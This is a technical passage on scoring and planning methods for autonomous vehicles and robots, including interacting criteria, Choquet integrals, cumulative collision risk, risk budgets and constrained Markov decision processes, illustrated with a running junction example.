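If this condition fails, a program that averages each column separately can choose the wrong action. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, construct a case where one plan is better on every criterion but worse overall. Their numbers could describe a delivery robot whose customers value a parcel at its punctuality multiplied by its condition:

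| Result | Punctuality | Condition | Value | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time but ruined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Intact but far too late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Mediocre on both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0% | 50% |

Plan A averages 0.50 on each criterion and plan B averages 0.42. But plan A never delivers a parcel of any value, while plan B has an average value of 0.06.

Ha and Haddawy prove that this cannot happen if the utility is a sum. It also cannot happen if punctuality and condition are statistically independent under both plans, provided that preferences over gambles on each criterion do not depend on the level of the other. Correlation between criteria can therefore reverse a choice when the criteria interact, but not when the utility is additive.

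The junction example satisfies additive independence only approximately. Saving 12 seconds is worth little to a passenger who has just been in a crash, so collisions and delay interact. But on the junction's scale, a certain collision would lower the score by 600, and making the delay irrelevant would lower it by at most another 0.4. Accelerating has a collision probability of 4 in 10,000, so the correction is 0.00016, far too small to affect the choice.

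### Adding probability and severity

A more serious error is to treat the probability and the severity of a harm as separate criteria and add them. The table rates two hazards on scales where higher numbers are worse, with a weight of 0.5 on each:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Weighted sum | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Likely moderate harm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

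Adding probability and severity can rank an event that cannot happen as worse than one that happens half of the time. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, which ranks the events correctly. The two criteria interact because severity makes no difference when the probability is zero and matters most when the harm is certain.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem. With a weight of 0.6 on probability, the impossible catastrophe drops to 0.40 and the moderate harm rises to 0.46, but an event that is certain but harmless now scores 0.60. Whatever the weights, either the impossible catastrophe or the certain but harmless event scores higher than the moderate harm.

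In Abbas's account of decision theory, probability determines how much an outcome's utility counts in the average, and is not another attribute of the outcome. He derives this from five rules, one of which is that a person facing two gambles with the same two prizes should choose the one with the better chance of the preferred prize. He argues that anyone who optimises an arbitrary risk score instead breaks at least one of the rules.

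The junction's collision column avoids the error because all collisions in that example count as equally severe. If accelerating risked a crash at 50 km/h and stopping risked only a bump from behind, the designer should multiply the probability of each collision by its severity and use the result as the safety criterion. Adding a separate column for impact speed would penalise an action for a violent crash even if that crash would almost never happen. Severity can have a separate column when every option leads to a collision, as in the simulated motorway emergency described earlier.

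The ranking of unsafe control actions for electric aircraft, described earlier, adds likelihood to criticality. An action with a likelihood of 0 tied with one with a likelihood of 1. The tie would make no sense if 0 meant impossible, but on a two-point scale 0 may have meant only "less likely", in which case the sum is a rough aid to sorting.

Multiplication requires a severity scale with a true zero, on which a harm with twice the number is twice as bad. This is rarely true of grades from 1 to 5. If each grade represents a tenfold increase, the designer should add the grades instead, because they are logarithms, and adding logarithms gives the same order as multiplying the original numbers.

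### The multiplicative utility function

Some interactions reflect what people value, so no calculation of the outcome can remove them. Suppose a delivery drone rates landing sites on how flat the ground is and how clear it is of obstacles. A perfectly flat site full of obstacles is of little use, and so is a clear site on a steep slope. For two criteria, the multiplicative utility function adds a term for doing well on both:

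u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here k₁ is the utility of a site with the best flatness and the worst clearance, and k₂ is the utility of a site with the reverse. To find k₁, the designer can ask the operator to compare the first site with a gamble between the best possible site and the worst. If the operator is indifferent when the chance of the best site is 20%, then k₁ is 0.2.

Suppose k₁ is 0.2 and k₂ is 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for the joint term. A site with utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.135 = 0.405, and a site with 0.6 on both scores 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.48. An equal-weight sum gives both sites 0.6. Unlike the weighted product, this function does not give a site a score of zero for failing on one criterion.

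For any number of criteria, the formula is:

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

The constants k₁ to kₙ determine k, because u must equal 1 when every utility is 1. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive and the criteria complement each other. If they sum to more than 1, k is negative and the criteria can partly replace each other, as with two radio links when the drone needs only one. If they sum to 1, k is zero and the function becomes the ordinary weighted sum.

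The multiplicative utility function is valid if preferences over gambles on any group of criteria do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. This condition is called mutual utility independence, and it is weaker than additive independence. Bacchus and Grove's example of health and wealth satisfies it, because the person prefers the gamble with the better chance of health whether or not she is wealthy. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives conditions that are easier to check. The number of assumptions equals the number of criteria, and each involves only a trade-off between two criteria or gambles on one. Keeney applied the method to a problem with six criteria about developing Mexico City's airport.

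In the multiplicative function, a single constant k determines whether all the criteria are complements or substitutes, so the function cannot represent flatness and clearance as complements and two radio links as substitutes at the same time. The multilinear function can, because it has a separate constant for every group of criteria. Ha and Haddawy consider the number of constants a drawback because it roughly doubles with each added criterion.

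In SAW, utilities below zero prevent a cut-off from hiding extreme risks, but in a multiplicative function they can reverse a preference. Suppose a designer used the constants 0.2 for safety and 0.3 for delay at the junction. One unit of delay utility is then worth 0.3 plus half the safety utility. When the car skidded, braking had a collision probability of 20 in 10,000, which is a safety utility of −1. A unit of delay utility would therefore be worth −0.2, so a longer delay would raise the score. In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, Fishburn and Keeney (1975) show more generally that if the overall utility has no upper or lower bound, either some preferences reverse or the function must be a sum.

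### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral handles interaction by giving weights to sets of criteria as well as to single criteria. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, define the weight of a set as the attractiveness of an option that is good on every criterion in the set and neutral on the rest. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion never lowers the weight. Weights that meet these conditions are called a capacity.

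Suppose the drone's operator gives flatness a set weight of 0.2, clearance 0.3 and both together 1. The calculation starts with the level that a site reaches on both criteria, which counts in full. Any performance above that level on one criterion counts only with that criterion's own set weight:

| Site | Flatness | Clearance | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.42 |
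| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

An equal-weight sum gives both sites 0.60, while the Choquet integral scores the balanced one higher. With more criteria, the Choquet integral starts with the lowest utility and adds the rise to each next-lowest utility in turn. Each rise is multiplied by the weight of the set of criteria that reach the higher level.

The result is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the order of the utilities. With two criteria, there are two cases:

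flatness higher: 0.2 × flatness + 0.8 × clearance

clearance higher: 0.7 × flatness + 0.3 × clearance

The weaker criterion always gets the larger weight. This also lets the method select the balanced action from the previous section, which no ordinary weights could select. With these set weights, the balanced action scores 0.4, the cautious one 0.2 and the fast one 0.3.

At the junction, the same set weights, with safety in place of flatness and delay in place of clearance, give maintaining speed 0.86, accelerating 0.72 and stopping 0.52. The car still maintains its speed, but its implied attitude to risk is strange. A collision risk of 1 in 10,000 counts as much as 4.7 seconds of delay when safety has the lower utility, but only as much as half a second when delay does. The car would treat a collision as about nine times less important whenever it was running late. Safety and time are not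 complements as flatness and clearance are, and a designer who wants a balanced score should first check that balance is desirable.

The anchors also matter more here than in SAW, where new weights can make up for a wider scale. In the Choquet integral, widening a scale can also change which criterion has the lower utility, and changing the weights on sets of criteria generally can't restore the old ranking. Grabisch and colleagues therefore require every criterion to have a "neutral" and a "good" level that mean the same across all criteria. For utilities below neutral, they recommend the Šipoš integral, a variant that evaluates the parts above and below neutral separately.

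A capacity can also include a mild veto. If every set of criteria without safety has weight 0, an action's score can never exceed its safety utility. This is still not a hard limit, because an action with a poor safety utility can win if all the other actions score even lower.

### Importance and interaction as numbers

Set weights are hard to interpret directly. Flatness has a set weight of 0.2, but adding it to a site that already has perfect clearance raises the score from 0.3 to 1, a gain of 0.7. Shapley importance, which comes from game theory, averages these gains over every order in which the criteria could be added:

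flatness: (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45

clearance: (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55

The importances always sum to 1, like ordinary weights, but the 0.45 for flatness is an average. Improving a site's flatness by 0.1 raises its score by 0.02 or 0.07, depending on which criterion is weaker. The increase can be 0.045 only if the improvement changes which criterion is weaker.

The interaction index measures how much more two criteria are worth together than separately. With only two criteria, it is the weight of the pair minus the two single weights, or 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. With more criteria, Grabisch and colleagues average the same difference over every set K of the remaining criteria:

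weight(K with both) − weight(K with the first) − weight(K with the second) + weight(K)

A positive index means that the two criteria complement each other, a negative index means that either can replace the other, and an index of zero means that they do not interact on average.

With *n* criteria, a full capacity has 2ⁿ − 2 free numbers, since only the weights of the empty and full sets are known in advance. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) recommends models that allow interactions only between pairs, so that decision-makers do not have to judge groups of three or more. As *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020) notes, the importances and the pairwise interaction indices determine such a model completely. Its score can be written as:

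score = (sum of importance × utility) − ½ × (sum over pairs of interaction index × difference in utility)

The formula uses the absolute value of the difference. For site A, this gives 0.57 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42, as before. The model is therefore an ordinary weighted sum with a penalty for imbalance between complements and a bonus for imbalance between substitutes.

| Number of criteria | Weighted sum | Pairwise-only model | Full capacity |
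|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 11 | 10 | 65 | 2,046 |

The table shows how many numbers a designer can choose freely. Even the pairwise-only model would need 65 numbers instead of 10 for eleven criteria, as in Furda and Vlacic's matrix. That model also cannot represent some plausible preferences. If a landing site is worthless unless it is flat, clear and within range, every single criterion and every pair has weight 0. The pairwise-only model calculates the weight of the full set from these weights, so the full set would get 0 instead of 1.

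Designers can estimate the set weights from examples instead of asking for them directly. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) explains that the score is linear in the set weights, so every stated preference limits their possible values. If an operator prefers site B to site A, B's score of 0.6 must exceed A's score of 0.3 + 0.6 × the set weight of flatness, so that weight must be below 0.5. This answer excludes half of the weight's possible values, but many capacities may fit a short list of answers equally well, and they can give different scores to a site that wasn't among the examples.

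### Restructuring the criteria

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that interaction often results from a poor choice of criteria. Speed and visibility interact because both affect whether the car can stop in time. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 63 metres from 80 km/h. In fog with 40 metres of visibility, only the slower car can stop within the visible distance. On a clear day with 300 metres of visibility, both can. If the designer replaces speed and visibility with the probability of a collision, the new criterion accounts for their interaction, and she can add it to delay as before.

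The junction's matrix already works this way. It has no columns for the truck's speed, the wetness of the road or the fog, because they all affect the choice through the collision probability. Replacing probability and severity with expected harm is another example. Restructuring can also remove double counting by making time to collision and distance to collision inputs to a single estimate.

Replacing interacting criteria with one predicted outcome, such as stopping distance, is usually better than using a complicated scoring formula, because engineers can test the prediction against measurements but cannot test an interaction index that way. However, this moves the difficulty into the prediction model, where a mistake is harder for an investigator to see than an error in a weight. It also works only when the interaction comes from the physical world. If customers reject parcels that are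 either late or damaged, the interaction comes from their preferences, which no measurement of lateness or damage will change. The designer could combine the two criteria into the probability of an acceptable delivery, but she would be choosing the interaction herself by defining "acceptable".

A compromise is to add scores for small groups of criteria, which can overlap. This is called generalised additive independence. For example, if passengers mind delays less in fog, one score might depend on speed and visibility and another on visibility and delay. Bacchus and Grove show that this split is valid when speed and delay are additively independent at every fixed level of visibility. With six criteria of five grades each, a complete table of utilities would have 15,625 entries. Scoring three non-overlapping pairs would take 75 entries, and a plain sum would take 30.

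*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) proves that if each term in a model involves at most two criteria, and better performance never lowers the total score, the designer can always choose terms that are never negative and never fall as performance improves. Someone reading the individual terms would then not find a better result with a lower score.

### Interaction in vehicles and military simulations

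The most familiar interaction in driving software, found in the NAVSIM score, is much simpler than a Choquet integral. The score's pass-or-fail factors make the value of progress depend on safety, but progress, comfort and time to collision still trade off at constant rates as long as those factors do not change.

Akay and colleagues consider decisions in which criteria seem especially likely to interact, such as whether a military vehicle should take a road that children are crossing, or whether to fire at a target next to a crowded area. They mention that non-linear methods can overcome some limits of a weighted sum, but their own example adds military advantage to proportionality.

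In the law of armed conflict, an attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A proportionality score that follows this definition already includes military advantage, so adding military advantage as another criterion counts it twice. Scoring civilian harm instead of proportionality would avoid the double counting, but a sum would then let enough military advantage offset any harm within the scale. A separate rule that excludes disproportionate attacks would follow the law more closely.

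The methods for measuring interaction suit problems like Keeney's airport better than driving, because analysts have time to interview the people responsible and check their answers. A car's designers can hold such interviews too, but they need preferences that remain valid in traffic situations the interviews did not cover. Neither NAVSIM nor the military example tests whether an interaction model would lead to better actions than a sum of well-chosen criteria.

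### The risk of failing any criterion

Some requirements must all hold at once, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of breaking each of three limits, on distance to other vehicles, lane position and jerk. The chance of breaking at least one is 1% if the failures always occur together, 2.97% if they are independent and 3% if they never coincide. This chance depends on how the failures are correlated, whereas a weighted sum of the three separate probabilities does not.

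In *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) study decisions that a program calculates from recorded situations, with a separate dataset for each criterion. They aim to use the same data to guarantee a limit on how often the decision will fail in new situations. They call the chance of failing one particular criterion its individual risk, and the chance of failing at least one criterion the joint risk.

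The guarantee depends on support scenarios, the recorded situations whose removal would change the decision. If only a few of many recorded situations are support scenarios, the decision probably suits new situations too. A simple way to bound the joint risk is to add up the bounds for each criterion, but this assumes that every individual risk could be close to its upper bound at the same time. Garatti and colleagues instead bound all the individual risks together, which rules out many of these extreme combinations.

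The collective bound is much lower than the sum of separate bounds when there are many criteria. In one numerical example, each criterion has 1,000 recorded situations, there are at most 100 support scenarios in total, and the guarantee has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. With one criterion, both bounds on the risk are about 15.8%. As criteria are added, the collective bound rises only to about 17.2%, while the sum passes 100% at about 50 criteria and so guarantees nothing. In another calculation, with 60 criteria, 1,500 situations for each and one support scenario per criterion, the collective bound is 7.3% and the sum is 106%.

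The collective bound stays low because the total number of support scenarios does not grow with the number of criteria. This is true, for example, of convex optimisation problems with a fixed number of adjustable quantities, such as controller settings. If each new criterion brought its own adjustable quantities, the bound could keep rising. The proof also requires independent samples and "non-degeneracy", meaning that the support scenarios alone almost always lead to the same decision as the full data. Garatti and colleagues leave relaxing this condition to later work.

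The result is therefore better suited to tuning a planner before use than to choosing among three manoeuvres at a junction. The example is purely numerical, and a joint risk of 17.2% would be far too high if avoiding a collision were one of the criteria. More data would lower the bound, but a jerky stop and a collision would still count as equal failures in the joint risk. A designer would need a separate, much stricter limit on the risk of a collision.

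## Risk that builds up over a sequence of decisions

Cumulative risk is the probability that harm occurs at least once over a sequence of decisions. It grows with every turn the car makes, even if the risk of each turn is limited to, for example, 2 in 10,000. It differs from the joint risk in the previous section, which is the probability of failing at least one of several criteria in a single decision.

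### How small risks add up

Let pₜ be the probability of a collision at step t, given that none has happened before. The car gets through the first step safely with probability 1 − p₁, through the first two with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and so on. The probability of at least one collision in *n* steps is therefore:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The formula is exact if each pₜ is the risk of step t given that the earlier steps went well. If pₜ is the average risk of step t over a fleet, the formula also requires the steps to be independent. Suppose one car in 100 has a badly adjusted sensor and a 1% risk of a collision on every turn, while the others have no risk at all. The average risk on the first turn is 1 in 10,000. With that figure, the formula gives a 9.5% risk of a collision over 1,000 turns, but the true risk is 1%, because 99 of the 100 cars never crash.

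Adding up the probabilities of each step never underestimates the cumulative risk (Boole's inequality). When the risks are small, the sum is also very close to the exact figure. Twenty steps at 1 in 10,000 add up to 0.2%, and the exact figure is 0.1998%. When the risks are large, the sum is far too high. Twenty steps at 5% add up to 100%, while the true cumulative risk is 64%.

Some robot software uses the exact formula to decide how long to act before planning again. The navigation system in *WAVE-Go* (2026) estimates the probability that each command in a sequence will fail if the earlier ones succeeded. It then carries out the longest sequence of 4, 8 or 16 commands that stays within a risk budget and passes a separate validity test. If each command had a 0.5% chance of failing, the three sequences would have cumulative risks of 2.0%, 3.9% and 7.7%, so a budget of 5% would allow eight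 commands. Accurate estimates for single steps do not ensure an accurate total, so the paper's calibration checks the total separately for each length. *WAVE-Go* describes the budget as an estimate, not a certified limit on collisions.

### Twenty junctions

Suppose the car's route has 20 junctions, each with the same three actions and figures as the junction in the running example.

| Plan | Cumulative risk | Total delay |
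|---|---|---|
| Accelerate every time | 0.80% | 0 s |
| Maintain speed every time | 0.20% | 60 s |
| Maintain speed at 8, stop at 12 | 0.092% | 168 s |
| Stop every time | 0.020% | 240 s |

If the operator caps the cumulative risk of the trip at 0.1%, the car can maintain its speed at at most 8 junctions, since a ninth would raise the risk to 0.101%. Accelerating at any junction would use too much of that 0.1%, so the third plan is the fastest that meets the cap.

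Scoring each junction separately cannot produce this plan, because all 20 decision matrices are the same and the car makes the same choice each time. With the usual weights, it maintains its speed at every junction and has twice the permitted risk. With a safety weight above 0.83, it stops at every junction and takes 72 seconds longer than necessary.

### When scoring each step separately is sound

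Without the cap, the usual score would have been right. At 3 seconds per 1 in 10,000 of risk, maintaining speed has a penalty of 6 seconds at each junction, or 120 seconds over the route. Accelerating every time has a penalty of 240 seconds, and stopping every time has a penalty of 246. Any mixture of actions is also worse than 120 seconds, because accelerating or stopping at any junction instead of maintaining speed raises the total.

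Choosing the best action at each step produces the best overall plan if three conditions hold. Delay and risk must each add up over time, which delays do exactly and small risks do approximately. Their relative weights must stay the same. Each action must also leave the later options and their consequences unchanged. Under these conditions, a car that plans only as far as the next junction does as well as one that plans its whole route.

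The first condition can also hold exactly for large risks if the designer measures risk as −ln(1 − p) instead of p. These values add up to −ln(1 − cumulative risk), so a cap on cumulative risk becomes a cap on their sum.

The designer should also add up penalties instead of utilities if the number of decisions can vary. Maintaining speed has a SAW score of 0.88, so 20 junctions give a total of 17.6 and 22 give 19.4. A navigation program that maximised this total would choose the route with two extra junctions, even though that route is slower and more dangerous.

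### Actions that use up the safety margin

The third condition fails when an action that looks good now leaves only bad options later. Suppose there is a pedestrian crossing just beyond the junction. A car that maintained its speed through the turn reaches the crossing with little room to brake, while a car that stopped first is still moving slowly. The table gives the best action available at the crossing in each case:

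| At the junction | At the crossing | Total risk | Total delay | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed: 1 in 10,000, 3 s | Brake hard: 5 in 10,000, 4 s | 6 in 10,000 | 7 s | 25 s |
| Stop: 0.1 in 10,000, 12 s | Brake gently: 0.2 in 10,000, 1 s | 0.3 in 10,000 | 13 s | 13.9 s |

Maintaining speed scores better than stopping (6 seconds against 12.3) when only the decision at the junction is counted, but stopping scores much better over both steps. Both calculations use the same weights and anchors, so a mistake in those can't explain the difference.

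The standard solution is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The program first finds the best action at the crossing for each speed at which the car might arrive, then adds that action's penalty to the penalty of the earlier action that led to that speed. The score for maintaining speed at the junction then includes the penalty for the hard braking that follows.

Looking ahead can also justify taking a risk early. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) describes a planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal even if part of the propulsion system fails on the way. In its example, the final plan succeeds with probability 0.951, compared with 0.878 for a plan found earlier in the search. All of the final plan's risk comes from the first manoeuvre, which takes the robot clear of an obstacle. After that,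 no failure can prevent the robot from reaching the goal. This is one scenario with assumed failure rates, but comparing only the first moves would have given no reason to accept the early risk.

### Scales that change between steps

The second condition, a constant exchange rate, fails when a program recalculates its scales from the options at each step. As an earlier section showed, under min-max normalisation the car stops when its only options are maintaining speed and stopping, but accelerates when it can also accelerate or swerve. If it has the first set of options at one junction and the second set at the next, it stops and then accelerates, with a total risk of 4.1 in 10,000 and a total delay of 12 seconds. Maintaining speed at both junctions would have led to a total risk of 2 in 10,000 and a total delay of 6 seconds. The car's choices are therefore Pareto-dominated over the two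 junctions, which fixed anchors would have prevented.

### Utility of totals and total of utilities

The first condition fails when what matters is a nonlinear function of the total. Suppose the passenger will miss a train if the whole trip is delayed by more than 150 seconds. At the last junction, a car that has lost 135 seconds can stop for 12 seconds and still arrive in time. If the car has already lost 145 seconds, the passenger will catch the train only if it maintains its speed. The junction is the same in both cases, so a decision matrix for that junction alone cannot show whether stopping would make the passenger miss the train.

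*Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, by Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues, gives an example with two objectives and a utility equal to the sum of their squares. The next step can add either (5, 1) or (3, 4) to the totals. If both totals are zero, the first option is better, by 26 to 25. If the program has already collected (1, 5), the totals become (6, 6) or (4, 9), and the second option is better, by 97 to 72. The usual remedy is to include the totals so far in the state, the description of the situation on which the program bases its choice.

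The earlier distinction between the utility of an average and the average utility also applies to totals. Suppose one route always loses 120 seconds, while another loses 60 or 180 with equal probability. Both lose 120 seconds on average, which is short enough to catch the train, so the utility of the average is the same for both. The average utility is lower for the second route because it misses the train half of the time.

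Ajridi and colleagues split a driving simulator's single reward into separate objectives, including progress, jerk, collisions and lane violations. The simulator's tasks include an unprotected left turn, the mirror image of the turn in the running example. The programs they trained maximise the utility of the average outcome. That suits a fleet operator who cares about averages over many trips better than a passenger who needs to catch a train on one particular trip.

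### Scoring whole plans

The most direct remedy is to list complete plans, discard those that exceed the risk cap and score the rest. With three possible actions at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion plans. If the junctions are identical, only the number of times the car takes each action matters, which leaves 231 combinations. If they differ, the program can work through the junctions in order and record the shortest delay so far for each amount of risk used. With risk measured in steps of 0.1 in 10,000, this takes about 6,000 calculations.

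Real driving is harder because later decisions depend on what the car sees along the way, so a plan has to specify an action for every situation that might arise. The car may also be unsure which situation it is in. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025) considers a robot that is uncertain about both the types and the positions of the objects around it. The paper defines the probability of safety as the probability that the robot stays in safe states along its whole path. It shows that calculating this probability by brute force is intractable, and presents methods that it reports are fast enough for real time.

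A Markov decision process describes such problems with a set of states, the actions possible in each, and the probabilities with which each action leads to the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs with limits. At the junctions, it would take this form:

minimise the expected total delay

subject to: expected total collision cost ≤ 0.1%

If a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the trip, the expected penalty equals the cumulative risk. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and it can choose actions at random. If the car maintains its speed with probability 4/9 at each junction and otherwise stops, its cumulative risk is 0.1% and its average delay is 160 seconds, 8 seconds less than with the best fixed plan. But the cap now holds only on average over trips. A trip on which the car happens to maintain its speed 12 times has a risk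 of 0.128%, which an operator may not accept.

### Can the right weight replace the cap?

Defenders of SAW can reply that a cap on total risk is equivalent to a weight on risk. Raising the weight makes the car take less risk, so some weight should bring the total down to the cap. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it turns the constrained problem back into a weighted sum.

The reply is often right. Suppose that 8 of the 20 junctions are busy, so that stopping takes 20 seconds, and 12 are quiet, so that it takes 8. The other figures stay the same. Maintaining speed then saves 18.9 seconds for each 1 in 10,000 of added risk at the busy junctions and 5.6 seconds at the quiet ones. If the exchange rate is between these two values, the car maintains its speed at the busy junctions and stops at the quiet ones. The total risk is 0.092% and the total delay is 120 seconds, and no other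 plan within the cap is faster. The car can also make each decision separately, as in ordinary SAW.

With 20 identical junctions, however, no rate produces the right plan. At rates below 1 second the car always accelerates, between 1 and 10 seconds it always maintains its speed, and above 10 seconds it always stops. At exactly 10 seconds, maintaining speed and stopping tie, so every mixture of them has the same total, and switching to stopping after 8 junctions scores no better than any other mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) likewise presents a simple constrained problem whose best policy does not result from any weighted sum of the rewards.

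Their solution is to let the multipliers change while the program runs and to include them in the state. At the junctions, the multiplier could rise by 0.5 seconds each time the car maintains its speed and fall by 0.4 seconds each time it stops. It would then hover around 10 seconds, and the car would stop five times for every four times it maintained its speed. That meets the cap on average in the long run, though on a single trip of 20 junctions the car might maintain its speed at nine of them and slightly exceed the cap.

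The right penalty for risk also depends on the whole route. On a route with 16 busy junctions and 24 quiet ones, the same cap allows only 6 turns at speed. Every penalty that worked on the shorter route would break the cap here, because the car would keep its speed at all 16 busy junctions. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) reports a similar problem for damaged robots that could take one of three routes or fall back on not setting out. The best fixed penalty changed with the risk target. According to the paper, this target does not limit falls or failed missions, and a robot that declined every mission would have no loss.

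When a designer chooses a multiplier to meet a cap, it no longer reflects their judgement of how bad a collision is. At the designer's original rate of 3 seconds, the car would maintain its speed at all 20 junctions on the mixed route, so the designer has to raise the rate to meet the operator's cap. They would have to change it again if the route or the cap changed, even though a collision would be just as bad as before.

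Another method keeps a fixed penalty but applies it only to plans that exceed the cap. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises every path that breaks the constraint. It proves that the best solution meets the constraint if the penalty is large enough. With 20 identical junctions, any penalty above 168 seconds is enough, because breaking the cap can never save more than that. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty, unlike earlier work that made the penalty infinite and aimed to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. The bounded penalty made it possible to prove limits on how much the program loses and how far it breaks the constraint while learning.

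### Sharing a risk budget among steps

A risk budget applies the cap directly. The car starts the trip with an allowance of 10 in 10,000 and subtracts the risk of each action it takes. Several simpler rules seem to do the same job but don't:

| Rule | Result at 20 identical junctions |
|---|---|
| Limit each junction to 0.5 in 10,000 | Stops every time: 0.020%, 240 s |
| Allow 2.5 in 10,000 for the next five junctions, renewed at each one | Can maintain speed every time: 0.20%, 60 s |
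| One budget, no reserve | Maintains speed 10 times, then has no permitted action |
| One budget, with a reserve for stopping at all later junctions | Maintains speed 8 times, then stops 12 times: 0.092%, 168 s |

The second rule fails because the car gets a fresh risk allowance each time it plans. At the first junction, it plans to maintain its speed twice and stop three times, with a total risk of 2.3 in 10,000. It takes the first turn at speed, then plans again and puts the turns at speed first again, so it never makes the stops that kept each plan within the allowance. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a planner of this kind can exceed the intended cap by a factor equal to the number of steps it looks ahead.

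Their own method guarantees a limit of this form:

probability of a collision by step T ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is the budget at the start and δ is the amount added at each step. Setting δ to zero caps the risk for one trip, and setting ρ₀ to zero limits the rate at which risk builds up. The planner subtracts the risk of each action, including the risk of an emergency stop immediately after it. If the planner finds no plan that fits the remaining budget, the vehicle makes that emergency stop, whose risk the planner has already subtracted.

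Huang and colleagues report that the method was safer and less cautious than strong alternatives in two simulated driving experiments, and they also ran it on a heavy truck. The guarantee depends on correct probabilities and on their definition of safety, which counts a stopped vehicle as safe even if something hits it. The junction example gives stopping a risk of 0.1 in 10,000 because a stopped vehicle can be hit, but under their definition that risk would be zero.

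A car can stay within its risk budget and still use it badly. Suppose the 12 quiet junctions on the mixed route come first. A car that uses its budget as early as possible maintains its speed at 8 quiet junctions and has to stop at every busy one, for a total delay of 216 seconds instead of 120. To avoid this, the car needs a forecast of the later junctions, or a penalty on risk that stops it from using the budget where it would save little time.

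### York's planner of 2016

Limits on whole plans have a longer history in robotics. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), for example, limits the probability that a plan violates any of a group of requirements that apply at different times. In *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences* (2016), Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly presented a planner that keeps risk separate from the other objectives throughout. They argued that combining risk with other objectives loses information, and that an average can hide risk.

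The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in random simulations and extends the promising ones. A separate risk model removes any action that is too dangerous. Risk is also one of the objectives to minimise, so the search returns a set of safe plans with different combinations of risk and cost. The program chooses among these plans only after the search, which is what "a posteriori preferences" means.

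In the test, a robot on a small grid had to reach a goal on the other side of a cliff and could slip downhill. When the probability of slipping was 0.5, the simulations were enough to find a plan that accounted for slipping. The researchers then reduced the probability to 1 in a million and set the acceptable risk of falling at 1 in 100 million. In 100,000 simulations, there was at best about a 10% chance of seeing a fall. Without the risk model, the planner therefore sent the robot by the shortest route, along the edge. With the risk model, it chose a path one square further from the cliff.

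This demonstrates well why rare disasters need their own calculation, but the grid is tiny and the safe path was obvious to the designers. The limit also applies to the risk of each action rather than the total risk. A thousand actions that each just met a limit of 1 in 100 million could add up to a total risk of 1 in 100,000.

To choose among the safe plans, Eastwood and colleagues adapted the British safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must reduce a risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They give £5 million per life saved as an example of a threshold for this test. The program sorts the plans by risk and compares each with the next riskier one.

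On the route with 20 identical junctions, the operator would compare stopping at every junction with maintaining speed at 8 of them. The safer plan takes 10 seconds longer for every 1 in 10,000 of risk it avoids. If avoiding that much risk is worth 3 seconds, the extra time is 3.3 times the benefit. An operator who considers a factor of 3 grossly disproportionate may use the faster plan, while one who sets the factor at 10 must stop at every junction. ALARP therefore still sets an exchange rate between time and risk, but the rate favours safety and applies only to plans that meet the limit. Because the program compares neighbouring plans and stops at the first one that saves too little time for its added risk, it may never consider a slightly riskier plan that saves far more.

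### Recent tests on robots

Robot planners still differ in the period their risk limit covers. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) combines all obstacles in one limit but applies it to each moment separately. A 1% limit at each of 100 moments would permit a cumulative risk of 63% if the risks were independent. In practice the risks are closely related, since a robot on a clear path at one moment is usually still on it a tenth of a second later. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) notes that planned paths are often much safer than the limit requires, so the robot gives up speed for no benefit. It tries to estimate the risk more accurately by assessing the risk from all the people in a crowd together.

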